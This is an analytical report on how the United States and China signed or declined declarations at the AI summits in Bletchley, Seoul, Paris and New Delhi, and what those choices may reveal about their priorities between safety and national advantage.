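# What US and Chinese signatures on AI summit declarations show about their priorities

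## The AI summits, their declarations and who signed them

Governments have held four international AI summits: at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each ended with at least one declaration, a text that governments agree on but that does not legally bind them. The hosts in Seoul and Paris called some of their texts "statements", but these are not legally binding either.

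The United States and China have not always joined the same declarations. Both joined the Bletchley Declaration. Only the United States joined in Seoul, China joined in Paris while the United States refused, and both joined in New Delhi. Their signatures get more attention than other countries' because of where the technology is made. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026) that the most advanced systems are made in the United States, "a little bit in China, and basically nowhere else".

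Observers disagree about what this record shows. Some think each government switched because it changed its mind about how much the dangers of AI matter compared with staying ahead of the other. Others think the governments were judging particular wording, or the institution that a text would strengthen, and that their view of the dangers did not change. Still others treat the lists of signatories as diplomacy, which helps a country's standing but has little to do with safety. Choosing between these readings depends partly on details that a list of four summits leaves out. Bletchley and Seoul each produced more than one declaration, and the hosts did not ask China to sign all of them.

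### How the summits work

No treaty set up the series and no organisation runs it. Britain called the first meeting, at Bletchley. Its participants then decided to hold more at six-month intervals, first in South Korea and then in France, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The summits soon fell behind that schedule. Seoul came a little over six months after Bletchley, Paris almost nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris.

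Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) describe how the summits are run in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo that draws on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. The series has no permanent secretariat and no fixed way of choosing the next host. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and the main focus has changed with the host's priorities. Velasco and colleagues think this loose arrangement helped at first, because it let each host bring in heads of government on its own terms, but they worry about its effect on continuity. It also means that a country can be missing from a list of signatories either because it refused to sign or because the host never invited it.

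The Bletchley and Seoul summits also each held two meetings on separate days. In one, ministers from a wide group of countries met, including China. In the other, a much smaller group of leaders met with AI companies and agreed a separate text. The wider meeting came first at Bletchley and second in Seoul. France and India dropped this arrangement and presented one main declaration to all participants.

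None of these declarations is legally binding. A treaty normally goes through ratification at home and then has the force of international law, so other states can hold a government to it. A summit declaration needs no ratification, and a government that ignores one risks some embarrassment but faces no court or penalty. The wording also leaves governments wide discretion. At Bletchley they resolved to cooperate "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. In New Delhi they took note of several schemes that the text itself labels voluntary. By contrast, a company that ignores the European Union's AI Act breaks the law. *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (Nam, 2024) described the Act as the first legally binding rule on AI, with risk classes and strict requirements.

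The declarations are therefore at least close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for whoever makes them, so governments with quite different aims can make them equally easily. But signing can still bring embarrassment, or a quarrel at home over a text that some voters dislike, so it is debatable how far the term applies.

Governments usually don't literally sign AI summit declarations. Britain introduced its list of Bletchley governments with "The countries represented were", the Seoul texts open with "We" and a list of countries, and India headed its list "Endorsing countries/international organizations". In this report, a government signed a declaration if it appears on the host's list of governments that agreed to the text, endorsed it or were represented. It declined if it was offered the text and stayed off the list. A government that was never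 offered the text did not decline it, even if its absence is conspicuous.

### Restraint, advantage and what counts as evidence

The underlying question in the argument about signatures is whether each government ranks safety above advantage or advantage above safety. A government ranks safety higher if it would rather see every country that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) hold back to some degree than see its own country push on and keep a lead over its rival. Holding back could mean slower releases, outside testing or agreed limits.

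The ranking is a government's preference between outcomes, which its conduct does not reliably reveal. A government that most wants restraint on both sides may still race because it expects the other side to cheat, while one that most wants the lead may agree to a pause because it thinks the pause will help it catch up. A government may also care about safety at home, and regulate for it, without any interest in slowing down together with a rival. Outsiders therefore have to infer the ranking from preference signals, which are observable acts that are more likely under one ranking than under another.

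When a country can choose whether to sign a summit declaration, its signature is some evidence of its priorities, because countries that share the declaration's priorities are more likely to sign. The evidence is weak if the country had other reasons to avoid the alternative. If it had no real alternative, its signature is hardly evidence, since most countries would have signed whatever their priorities. If a country wasn't invited, its missing signature shows nothing about its own priorities, though it may show something about the host's.

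Much of the confusion over the AI summits comes from assuming that an absent country chose to stay away. The record below therefore lists invitation, attendance and signature separately.

### The record

| Declaration | Date | On the list | US: invited / attended / signed | Represented by | China: invited / attended / signed | Represented by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes / yes / yes | Vice President Kamala Harris | Yes / yes / yes | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology |
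| Bletchley safety-testing statement (leaders' session) | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes / yes / yes | Vice President Harris | No / unclear / no | China says Wu attended a meeting that day |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders' session) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes / yes / yes | Vice President Harris | No / no / no | Nobody |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes / yes / yes | A government delegation | Yes / yes / no | A senior official |
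| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Yes / yes / no | Vice President JD Vance | Yes / yes / yes | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| New Delhi Declaration | 19 February 2026 | 90 countries and 2 organisations | Yes / yes / yes | Michael Kratsios of the White House | Yes / barely / yes | A very small presence |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government announced the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit and emphasised which countries had joined. Its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), presented the meeting as the first to bring together the leading AI nations, including the United States and China. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke of agreement among "the world's greatest AI powers". The governments accepted that frontier AI could do very serious harm and that they should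 study the danger together, but they did not commit to slowing its development.

The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the full list of countries, including the United States and China. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States, though The National (2023) described her part as a series of engagements in London, including a meeting with Sunak. China sent Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology. The list doesn't show this wide gap in rank because it gives each government one line.

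On the second day, a smaller group agreed a second text. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the leaders' session, lists ten countries and the EU: the Group of Seven (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. It also lists ten AI companies, none of them Chinese. The governments planned to collaborate on testing new models before and after release, including for national-security risks, and to work with other governments that had "aligned interests". China is not on the list, which is unsurprising because governments do not usually share national-security tests with their main rival.

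There was a minor dispute over whether a Chinese official took part that day. Britain had not listed China among its "like-minded" participants, no Chinese delegate appeared in the official handshakes or group photograph, and the British government declined to explain the absence. China's science ministry then said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, The Japan Times reported.

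The two versions may well be compatible. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that on 2 November leaders and companies agreed the plan for testing, and participants agreed to support a scientific report on the state of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The summary also records digital ministers' commitment to work on the report together, and all the countries in attendance welcomed it. Wu could have been in a ministers' meeting about the report while the leaders discussed testing elsewhere. This is a guess, but it would explain both the Chinese claim and the British list.

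Where Wu spent the day matters little to the signing record. CSIS wrote that Seoul copied Bletchley's invitation list, with China invited only to the ministerial meeting. If so, China never had the chance to accept or refuse the testing statement.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together and reused the format. The leaders met online on 21 May, the day before the ministers. Nam reported from a briefing at the Korean presidential office that the hosts had invited the leaders of the Group of Seven, Singapore and Australia, and the heads of international organisations such as the United Nations. The hosts did not invite China to the leaders' session, but China had by then confirmed that it would send a senior official to the ministers' session.

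The leaders' session produced the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation among AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments had set up to test models and study their risks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has this text and the ministers' text on one page, so readers may confuse the two. The same ten countries and the EU backed both the Seoul Declaration and the Bletchley testing statement. Harris again represented the United States, according to The Washington Times (2024).

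Ministers agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in person on 22 May. It is a separate document with a different list of signatories. It deals at some length with severe risks, meaning very large harms that frontier AI could cause, for example by helping someone make biological weapons or by evading human oversight. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed it, including the United States but not China.

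China attended the meeting but is not among the signatories listed in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A note to editors below the list confirms that Chinese officials, academics and companies took part in person, that China engaged in the day's discussions on AI safety, and that Britain looked forward to further engagement. The note does not explain why China is missing from the list.

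China was the only government listed as attending the AI Seoul Summit that did not join the Ministerial Statement. The UK Government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes twenty governments, and the other nineteen all joined. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives a slightly shorter attendance list, without Italy, and China is again the only government on it that did not adopt the text.

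Eight countries joined the statement without appearing on the British participants list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. So a country apparently did not have to attend in order to join. Brazil, Ireland and China are on the Bletchley list but not on the Ministerial Statement. Brazil and Ireland are missing from the participants list too, so their absence may only mean that they skipped a smaller summit. China is on the participants list, so non-attendance cannot explain its absence from the statement.

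This is the main reason for saying that China declined. None of the official lists records an offer to join, and a delegation may leave a statement unsigned for a mundane reason, such as late instructions from its capital. But China at least passed up a chance to join, since the hosts had invited it to the session that adopted the statement, it took part in the discussions, and it was the only participating government not on the list.

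Some accounts, including the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024), report that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement. The official list and the Japanese record contradict this. The regulatory news service MLex reported on the day, in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), that China was present but not part of the agreements.

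The mistake probably arose because the foundation's account discusses Chinese officials and Chinese companies together, and a Chinese company did sign a separate document in Seoul. As The Washington Times noted, Zhipu AI was among the sixteen firms that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by developers. Zhipu's signature committed only the company and did not add China to the ministers' list.

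A more common mistake is to write of "the Seoul declaration" as though there had been only one. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives Seoul eleven signatories in a comparison of the summits, which is correct for the leaders' text but omits the ministers' text. The difference hardly matters for most countries, but it does for China. On consecutive days, the hosts excluded China from the leaders' text, and China attended the ministers' session but did not sign the ministers' text. Someone who knows about only one of the texts will learn of either the exclusion or the refusal, but not both.

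### Paris, February 2025

France, with India as co-chair, chose to hold a much larger summit in Paris than the British had held at Bletchley. CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas the British government had put attendance at Bletchley at about 150 people. CSIS said the size made consensus much harder but served France's wish to attract investment. China signed the main text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, for what CSIS called very different reasons.

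Both the United States and China had the chance to sign in Paris. Vice President JD Vance gave his first foreign address there, and China Daily (2025) reported the American position as a refusal to sign. China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, who was far more senior than its delegate at Bletchley. Britain also refused to sign, fifteen months after it had started the summit series and written its founding text. Very few people would conclude from this alone that Britain had stopped caring about the dangers of AI.

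The United States refused to sign in Paris three weeks after Donald Trump took office, whereas Joe Biden's administration had joined all the earlier texts. The change of government is an obvious possible explanation for the American switch between Seoul and Paris. A change of government cannot explain China's switch between the same two summits, because China had the same leadership at every meeting.

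### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was larger again, with hundreds of thousands of visitors over six days. It was the first in the series held in the Global South, and the Indian government focused it largely on development and economic opportunity. The New Delhi Declaration is dated 19 February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, including China and the United States.

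Neither government's conduct at the summit suggested this would happen. Perrigo described China as "all but absent". The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, when much of official China is on holiday, and Perrigo also called China the host's strategic adversary. Either fact could explain a thin delegation, and it is hard to tell from outside which one does. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the White House, told the summit on 20 February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. A day later, India published the list of endorsers, which included the United States.

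China signed the declaration in New Delhi despite sending hardly anyone to the summit, whereas in Seoul it had sent representatives but not signed. The United States also signed in New Delhi, a year after the same administration had refused to in Paris, so a change of government cannot explain its return.

The signatories include governments that agree on very little, such as Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. None of them found anything in this text that kept them from signing.

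### Why the totals differ

Other sources give different signatory counts, most of them defensible. The most common reason is that the European Union is listed alongside countries, although it is not one. The Bletchley Declaration has 28 signatories without the EU and 29 with it. Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety* gives the figure as 29. The British press release refers to 28 countries "as well as the EU" in one passage but includes the EU among the 28 in another.

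Velasco and colleagues also give 28 for Bletchley, but their figure matches the official one only by coincidence. They counted the participants Britain invited, which excludes Britain itself and includes the EU.

The second reason signatory counts differ is that some signatories joined late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, which brought the list to 29 countries and the EU. The first count in Paris was 58 countries, and BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration* noted at the time that more might join. China Daily added the European Union and the African Union to the 58, which makes 60. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64, including the Vatican and both unions. The higher figures probably include signatories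 that joined later.

The New Delhi declaration is the only one whose growth in signatories can be followed almost name by name. During the summit, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories. The first official total, on 21 February, was 88. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks this down into 86 countries and two international organisations, although its headline describes all 88 as countries. The organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91.

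The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives an intermediate list of 89 names, which includes Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica or Guatemala. The foreign ministry's list of 92 includes those two and Colombia. Counts of 88, 89, 91 and 92 therefore probably come from correct lists from different days.

Attendance figures are less reliable than signature figures, especially for Seoul. The British participants list has twenty governments and the Japanese one nineteen. Velasco and colleagues write that the same 28 participants attended as at Bletchley. In its programme for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the UK Government promised representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations at the ministers' session. Some of these figures probably count those invited and others those who came, and CSIS noted that attendance was lower than at Bletchley.

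This uncertainty does not affect China or the United States. Both were on the Bletchley list from the first day. Every count of the Paris signatories includes China and excludes the United States. Both were among the first 88 signatories in New Delhi, since the names of all later signatories are known and neither country is among them.

### The tally

The United States signed five of the six declarations and China signed three. The difference comes from two declarations issued at leaders' sessions to which the hosts did not invite China. Both governments could sign the other four, which were Bletchley, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, Paris and New Delhi. Each signed three of them, with the United States declining the Paris statement and China the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

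## The view that the reversals show changed priorities

Perhaps the most natural explanation of the signing record is that the two governments' priorities changed, with the United States moving towards national advantage before the Paris summit and China moving towards shared safety. The argument is much stronger for the United States, because its officials explained their priorities in public and then acted on them.

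### Vance's speech in Paris

The Biden administration had a domestic AI safety policy when it joined the early declarations. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Biden issued an executive order (a presidential instruction to federal agencies) on AI. The order called for testing AI systems before their release (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and on 23 January 2025 he signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

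Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to the Paris summit less than three weeks later. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", be free of ideological bias and create jobs for American workers, and that the administration would avoid excessive regulation.

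Vance spent much of the speech on regulation, saying that too much of it could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He criticised the European Union's rules on online content and data protection, and warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He also said that dominant companies often ask for safety rules, so political leaders should check whether the rules would benefit the public or just those companies.

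He also said that the United States led in AI and that the administration planned to keep that lead, with the most powerful systems built at home on American chips. He promised to work with allies to keep adversaries from acquiring threatening AI capabilities. He did not name China, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, thought he was alluding to it when he warned about cheap technology from authoritarian regimes.

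The best-known line of Vance's speech is that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He therefore put opportunity ahead of safety without dismissing safety. He also warned that choosing to "hold ourselves back" on AI could endanger the political project that the American founders began. That comes close to rejecting restraint altogether, but he was arguing mainly against European-style regulation, and he never considered whether the United States should hold back if China did the same.

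Vance's speech did not mention the declaration that his government was refusing to sign. Hallam used the speech to explain the refusal, and RTHK (2025) reported that a source close to the organisers was not surprised by it, given the American position on regulation. These are reasonable inferences, though news reports also gave objections to the declaration's wording as a reason.

People who liked Vance's speech and people who worried about it agreed that US priorities had changed. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed it as a rejection of Europe's precautionary approach in favour of letting companies innovate without asking permission. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the speech, along with OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, as an example of a growing tendency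 to present AI as a security contest.

### The renamed institute and the action plan

A government can give a speech without acting on it, so the view that priorities changed needs support from what governments did. Its supporters can point to two decisions from the summer of 2025.

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The centre's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards.

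Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, took the institute's new name as a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities". He described a shift from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. This clearly expresses the view that US priorities changed, although Carvao was writing about the institute, not summit signatures.

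But the centre kept much of its safety work. Its tasks also include voluntary agreements with developers and tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, biological threats or chemical weapons. These tests resemble those that the United States and its allies had planned in the leaders' session at Bletchley. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which said the decision continued the institute's core mission under a new name. CSIS noted that Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name days after the Paris summit, so the word alone is a poor guide to what such a body does. The new instructions about foreign regulation and dominance support Carvao's view better than the name change does.

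The second decision was the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July. Its introduction says that the United States must win the race for global dominance in AI, as it won the space race. It quotes Vance's Paris speech against onerous regulation. It also says that too many AI initiatives in bodies such as the United Nations, the G7 and the G20 have promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* compares the plan with China's and concludes that the American plan prioritizes technological primacy and treats partners largely as customers or obstacles.

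The plan also takes some severe risks seriously, which suggests that the government still cares about preventing catastrophe. It says that the most powerful systems may soon pose new dangers involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it directs CAISI to test for them with the developers. It would also require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement on the grounds that voluntary promises are not enough.

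The plan contains no proposal for the United States and China to limit anything together. Its chapter on diplomacy instead recommends exporting American technology to allies, countering Chinese influence, and tightening controls on chips and the equipment that makes them. So the administration wanted protection against some severe risks and also wanted to win the competition with China. The plan is much better evidence of how the administration ranked safety against advantage than the missing signature in Paris, because the plan sets out what agencies should do and for what purpose.

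### China's move from Seoul to Paris

On the same view, China's interest in shared safety grew between the Seoul and Paris summits. Hallam reported that China's signature in Paris surprised some observers. Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) reported the signature under a headline about China showing signs of cooperation.

Some Chinese conduct fits this view. Around the time of the Paris summit, China announced CnAISDA as its answer to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, though CSIS noted that it works differently from the American and British ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called CnAISDA a significant victory for a group of Chinese policy advocates who had long warned about catastrophic risks, but was unsure how much influence it would have within China.

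Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, makes the broader case in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025). He points out that Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks at a Politburo study session in April 2025, and that China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators require safety assessments before companies release generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. China also issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

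This is decent evidence that the Chinese government cares about AI risks inside China, but weaker evidence that its priorities changed between Seoul and Paris. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China had been building the world's most extensive AI regulations for about four years, and that the early ones were meant to protect its control over information online. So China was already regulating AI when it declined to sign in Seoul. Some of Tse's other examples come from after Paris. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing also did not present the Paris signature as a change. RTHK reported him saying that Beijing had always taken part in global cooperation on AI, though he would probably have said this whether or not its priorities had changed.

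The conduct of Chinese companies gives this view little support. Zhipu was the only one to sign the safety commitments in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the drafters had also approached other Chinese firms, and it thought that those firms' absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. More firms signed later, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published the safety framework it promised. Across all countries, eight of the twenty signatories had failed to keep their commitment.

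China declined to sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which dealt with severe risks at length, but signed the Paris declaration, even though CSIS found that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents there. This is the main problem with the view that China's priorities changed, because a growing interest in shared safety would not obviously produce that pattern. China also had diplomatic reasons to sign in Paris.

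### How researchers have used the signatures

Researchers have mostly drawn more modest conclusions from the lists of signatories. Siddiqui and colleagues treat the Bletchley Declaration as a sign that the United States and China share some concerns about AI, including catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, and China's absence from the Seoul statement as a sign that this agreement has limits. They do not infer that China's priorities changed in the six months between the two.

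Their own study compared 44 policy documents from American and Chinese governments and companies. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its domestic audience. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, so there was a good deal of agreement on paper about risk just a month before China declined to sign in Seoul. The areas of overlap included topics such as transparency and reliability, which are quite different from biological weapons, but the comparison still makes it hard to treat a missing signature as a lack of concern.

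Other researchers use the lists of signatories for different purposes. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, mention that both the US and China signed at Bletchley as an achievement of British diplomacy. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the lists from Bletchley and Paris to describe how international cooperation on AI is slowly expanding to more countries.

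*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) comes closer to the changed-ranking view. It describes a shift "from safety to action" between Bletchley and Paris and calls Trump's election a pivotal moment in it. But it describes the shift as global and reinforced by the Paris summit. France had itself replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name, and CSIS thought Vance clearly agreed with President Emmanuel Macron's emphasis on opportunity and investment. About sixty governments and organisations went along with the same shift and signed, so a preference for opportunity over safety cannot be the whole reason the United States refused.

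### What the view predicts

If the United States now puts its own advantage first, it is likely to keep declining safety declarations, at least under its current leadership. If China now gives more weight to shared safety, it is likely to sign further texts on severe risks, including some that require commitments from it.

New Delhi was the first test of the view's prediction about the United States, and the administration that had refused to sign in Paris signed there. A defender of the view could answer that the New Delhi Declaration was mostly about development and asked for no restraint, so a government bent on winning could easily sign it. That may be true, but the Paris statement was not much of a safety text either. If the New Delhi Declaration has too little safety content for the signature to count against the view, then the refusal in Paris, which the view was meant to explain,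 cannot count in its favor.

Later US domestic policy also does not fit easily into a simple story of safety losing out. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a plan to vet advanced models for national-security risks 30 days before their public release. Nitansha Bansal called the order a landmark shift toward caution in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) disputes the widespread description of the order as a reversal, citing a clause that says nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

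The order concerns safety at home, so it does not refute the claim that the administration puts advantage first. Sheehan expects both countries to keep advancing the technology while reducing risks because each thinks its own security requires it, whatever the other does. But the order makes it harder to read the Paris refusal as a sign of indifference to safety.

### The change of president

One objection is that the American reversal followed a change of president, so it may show only one administration's priorities, which the next president could change.

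Defenders of the changed-ranking view can accept most of this objection. The government in office signs declarations, funds testing and negotiates with China, so its ranking matters even if it lasts only four years. But accepting the objection limits the claim to the second Trump administration, since one change of president is not enough to tell whether the country's priorities have changed permanently.

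Siddiqui and colleagues found considerable continuity in US AI policy from Trump's first term through Biden's to Trump's second. All three administrations tried to shape global technical standards, restricted China's access to advanced chips, and kept some willingness to negotiate with Beijing. They thought the most notable shift so far was in framing, with Trump's officials avoiding the word "safety". They probably understated the change, because they wrote before the safety institute was renamed and the action plan was released, and they cited the institute's survival as evidence of continuity. Still, the policies they list require far more of a government than signing a declaration does, and those policies changed less than the signatures did.

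### Export controls under Biden

The other objection is that the United States may not have ranked safety above advantage under Biden, in which case it could not have switched the two in 2025. American controls on semiconductor exports to China began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Biden's officials were thus trying to hold back Chinese AI in the same years that they signed declarations on AI safety.

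American and Chinese envoys held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports that the Chinese side apparently complained about the chip controls, while the American side raised China's possible misuse of AI and the need for safety measures. The Biden administration evidently saw no contradiction between discussing safety with China and denying it chips.

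Chip controls, however, can be a safety measure if the government imposing them thinks its rival would misuse the technology, and American officials partly justified the controls this way. A country may also feel more able to slow down and test its systems if it has a comfortable lead. An administration that put safety first could therefore have signed at Bletchley and restricted chips for the same reason.

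But an administration that put the US lead in AI first could have done the same things, because the declarations did not require it to give up export controls or anything else that kept it ahead. Its signatures therefore don't show whether it ranked safety or the lead first. The Trump administration can also justify controls on safety grounds, as Vance did in Paris when he promised to prevent adversaries from acquiring threatening AI capabilities.

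The change of president did not make chip policy consistently tougher, either. *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership* recounts that Trump at first banned chip sales to China, as Biden had, but in mid-July 2025 pledged to let Nvidia and AMD sell it some advanced chips. His action plan, published the same month, called for stricter enforcement of export controls. Perhaps the administration saw sales of American technology as another form of advantage. But judged only by how hard each president tried to keep advanced chips from China, US policy did not clearly move towards advantage in 2025, and may have moved slightly away from it.

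## The view that governments were judging the text and the forum

Governments may treat summit declarations the way people sometimes treat petitions, refusing to sign one they half agree with because of one paragraph or the organisation behind it. On this view, the United States and China each decided whether to sign based on the text and which institutions it would strengthen. Their ranking of safety against advantage either stayed the same or played no part in the decision.

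This view can explain better than the previous one why the Trump administration refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi a year later. However, it explains refusals too easily. Every declaration contains something a government might dislike, so a defender of the view can usually find a suitable clause afterwards. The view is much more convincing when people reported the objections at the time or predicted them.

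### What the United States objected to in Paris

The US government gave no official reason for its refusal. Reuters reported that it did not immediately explain, and the Law Gazette wrote that it "declined to set out its reasons". The British prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American reasons, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Many reporters used Vance's speech to explain the refusal. More specific explanations all come from press reports, mostly citing unnamed people.

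The report with the clearest source concerns multilateralism, meaning governance through international bodies with many members. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a Financial Times article, cites an official who was at the talks over the text and said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The official had first-hand knowledge but worked for a government that signed, and so had a side in the dispute.

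A Times article reposted on Storyfa says that the United States pushed the drafters to remove language about "inclusive" AI, making AI sustainable, and international frameworks. CSIS adds references to diversity, though it too says only that the United States "reportedly" objected. France would have found it hard to meet these objections with small cuts, because "inclusive" and "sustainable" are both in the statement's title and the official text begins by linking its actions to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (AI Action Summit, 2025).

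At least one publication predicted the refusal the week before the summit. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft dated 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump took office, and said American officials were unlikely to sign because of the draft's focus on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing a similar final text would not be in the new administration's interests. Because these judgments were published before the summit, they are better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards. The draft also barely mentioned AI risks, so the prediction can't have rested on the administration's dislike of safety language.

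The forum mattered as well as the wording. In the leaked draft, participants reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel, both United Nations projects. The final text kept at least part of this. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that the signatories called for better AI governance through a "global dialogue". An American signature would have helped advance a United Nations process, whatever the administration thought about the dangers of AI.

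One report fits this view less well. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI, relays a story in The Times that the United States had insisted on no mention of the environmental impact of AI, the United Nations, or existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a researcher on AI risk who was in Paris. The objections to mentioning the environment and the United Nations match the other reports. But existential risk is a safety matter, and a government that wants it left out is objecting to more than diplomatic language.

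If the story is accurate, it is evidence of the administration's attitude to safety, but it probably doesn't explain why the US refused to sign. The leaked draft already had nothing on catastrophic risks. Transformer traced the omission to the French organisers, whose summit chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction". The final documents also had very little on safety. So the Americans apparently got what they wanted on existential risk and still refused, which suggests the remaining dispute was about the other items.

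### Britain's refusal of the same text

Britain also did not sign the Paris declaration, and unlike the United States it gave a reason. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Five months later, Baroness Twycross, a minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025).

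Taken at face value, Britain's objection was nearly the reverse of the American one. The Americans reportedly wanted less in the text about international governance, while the British wanted it to be clearer on the subject. The Americans also reportedly objected to environmental language, but Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same event. Britain also complained that the statement covered security too thinly, the part of the subject closest to severe risks. A list of signatories doesn't show these differences because both countries are simply absent from it.

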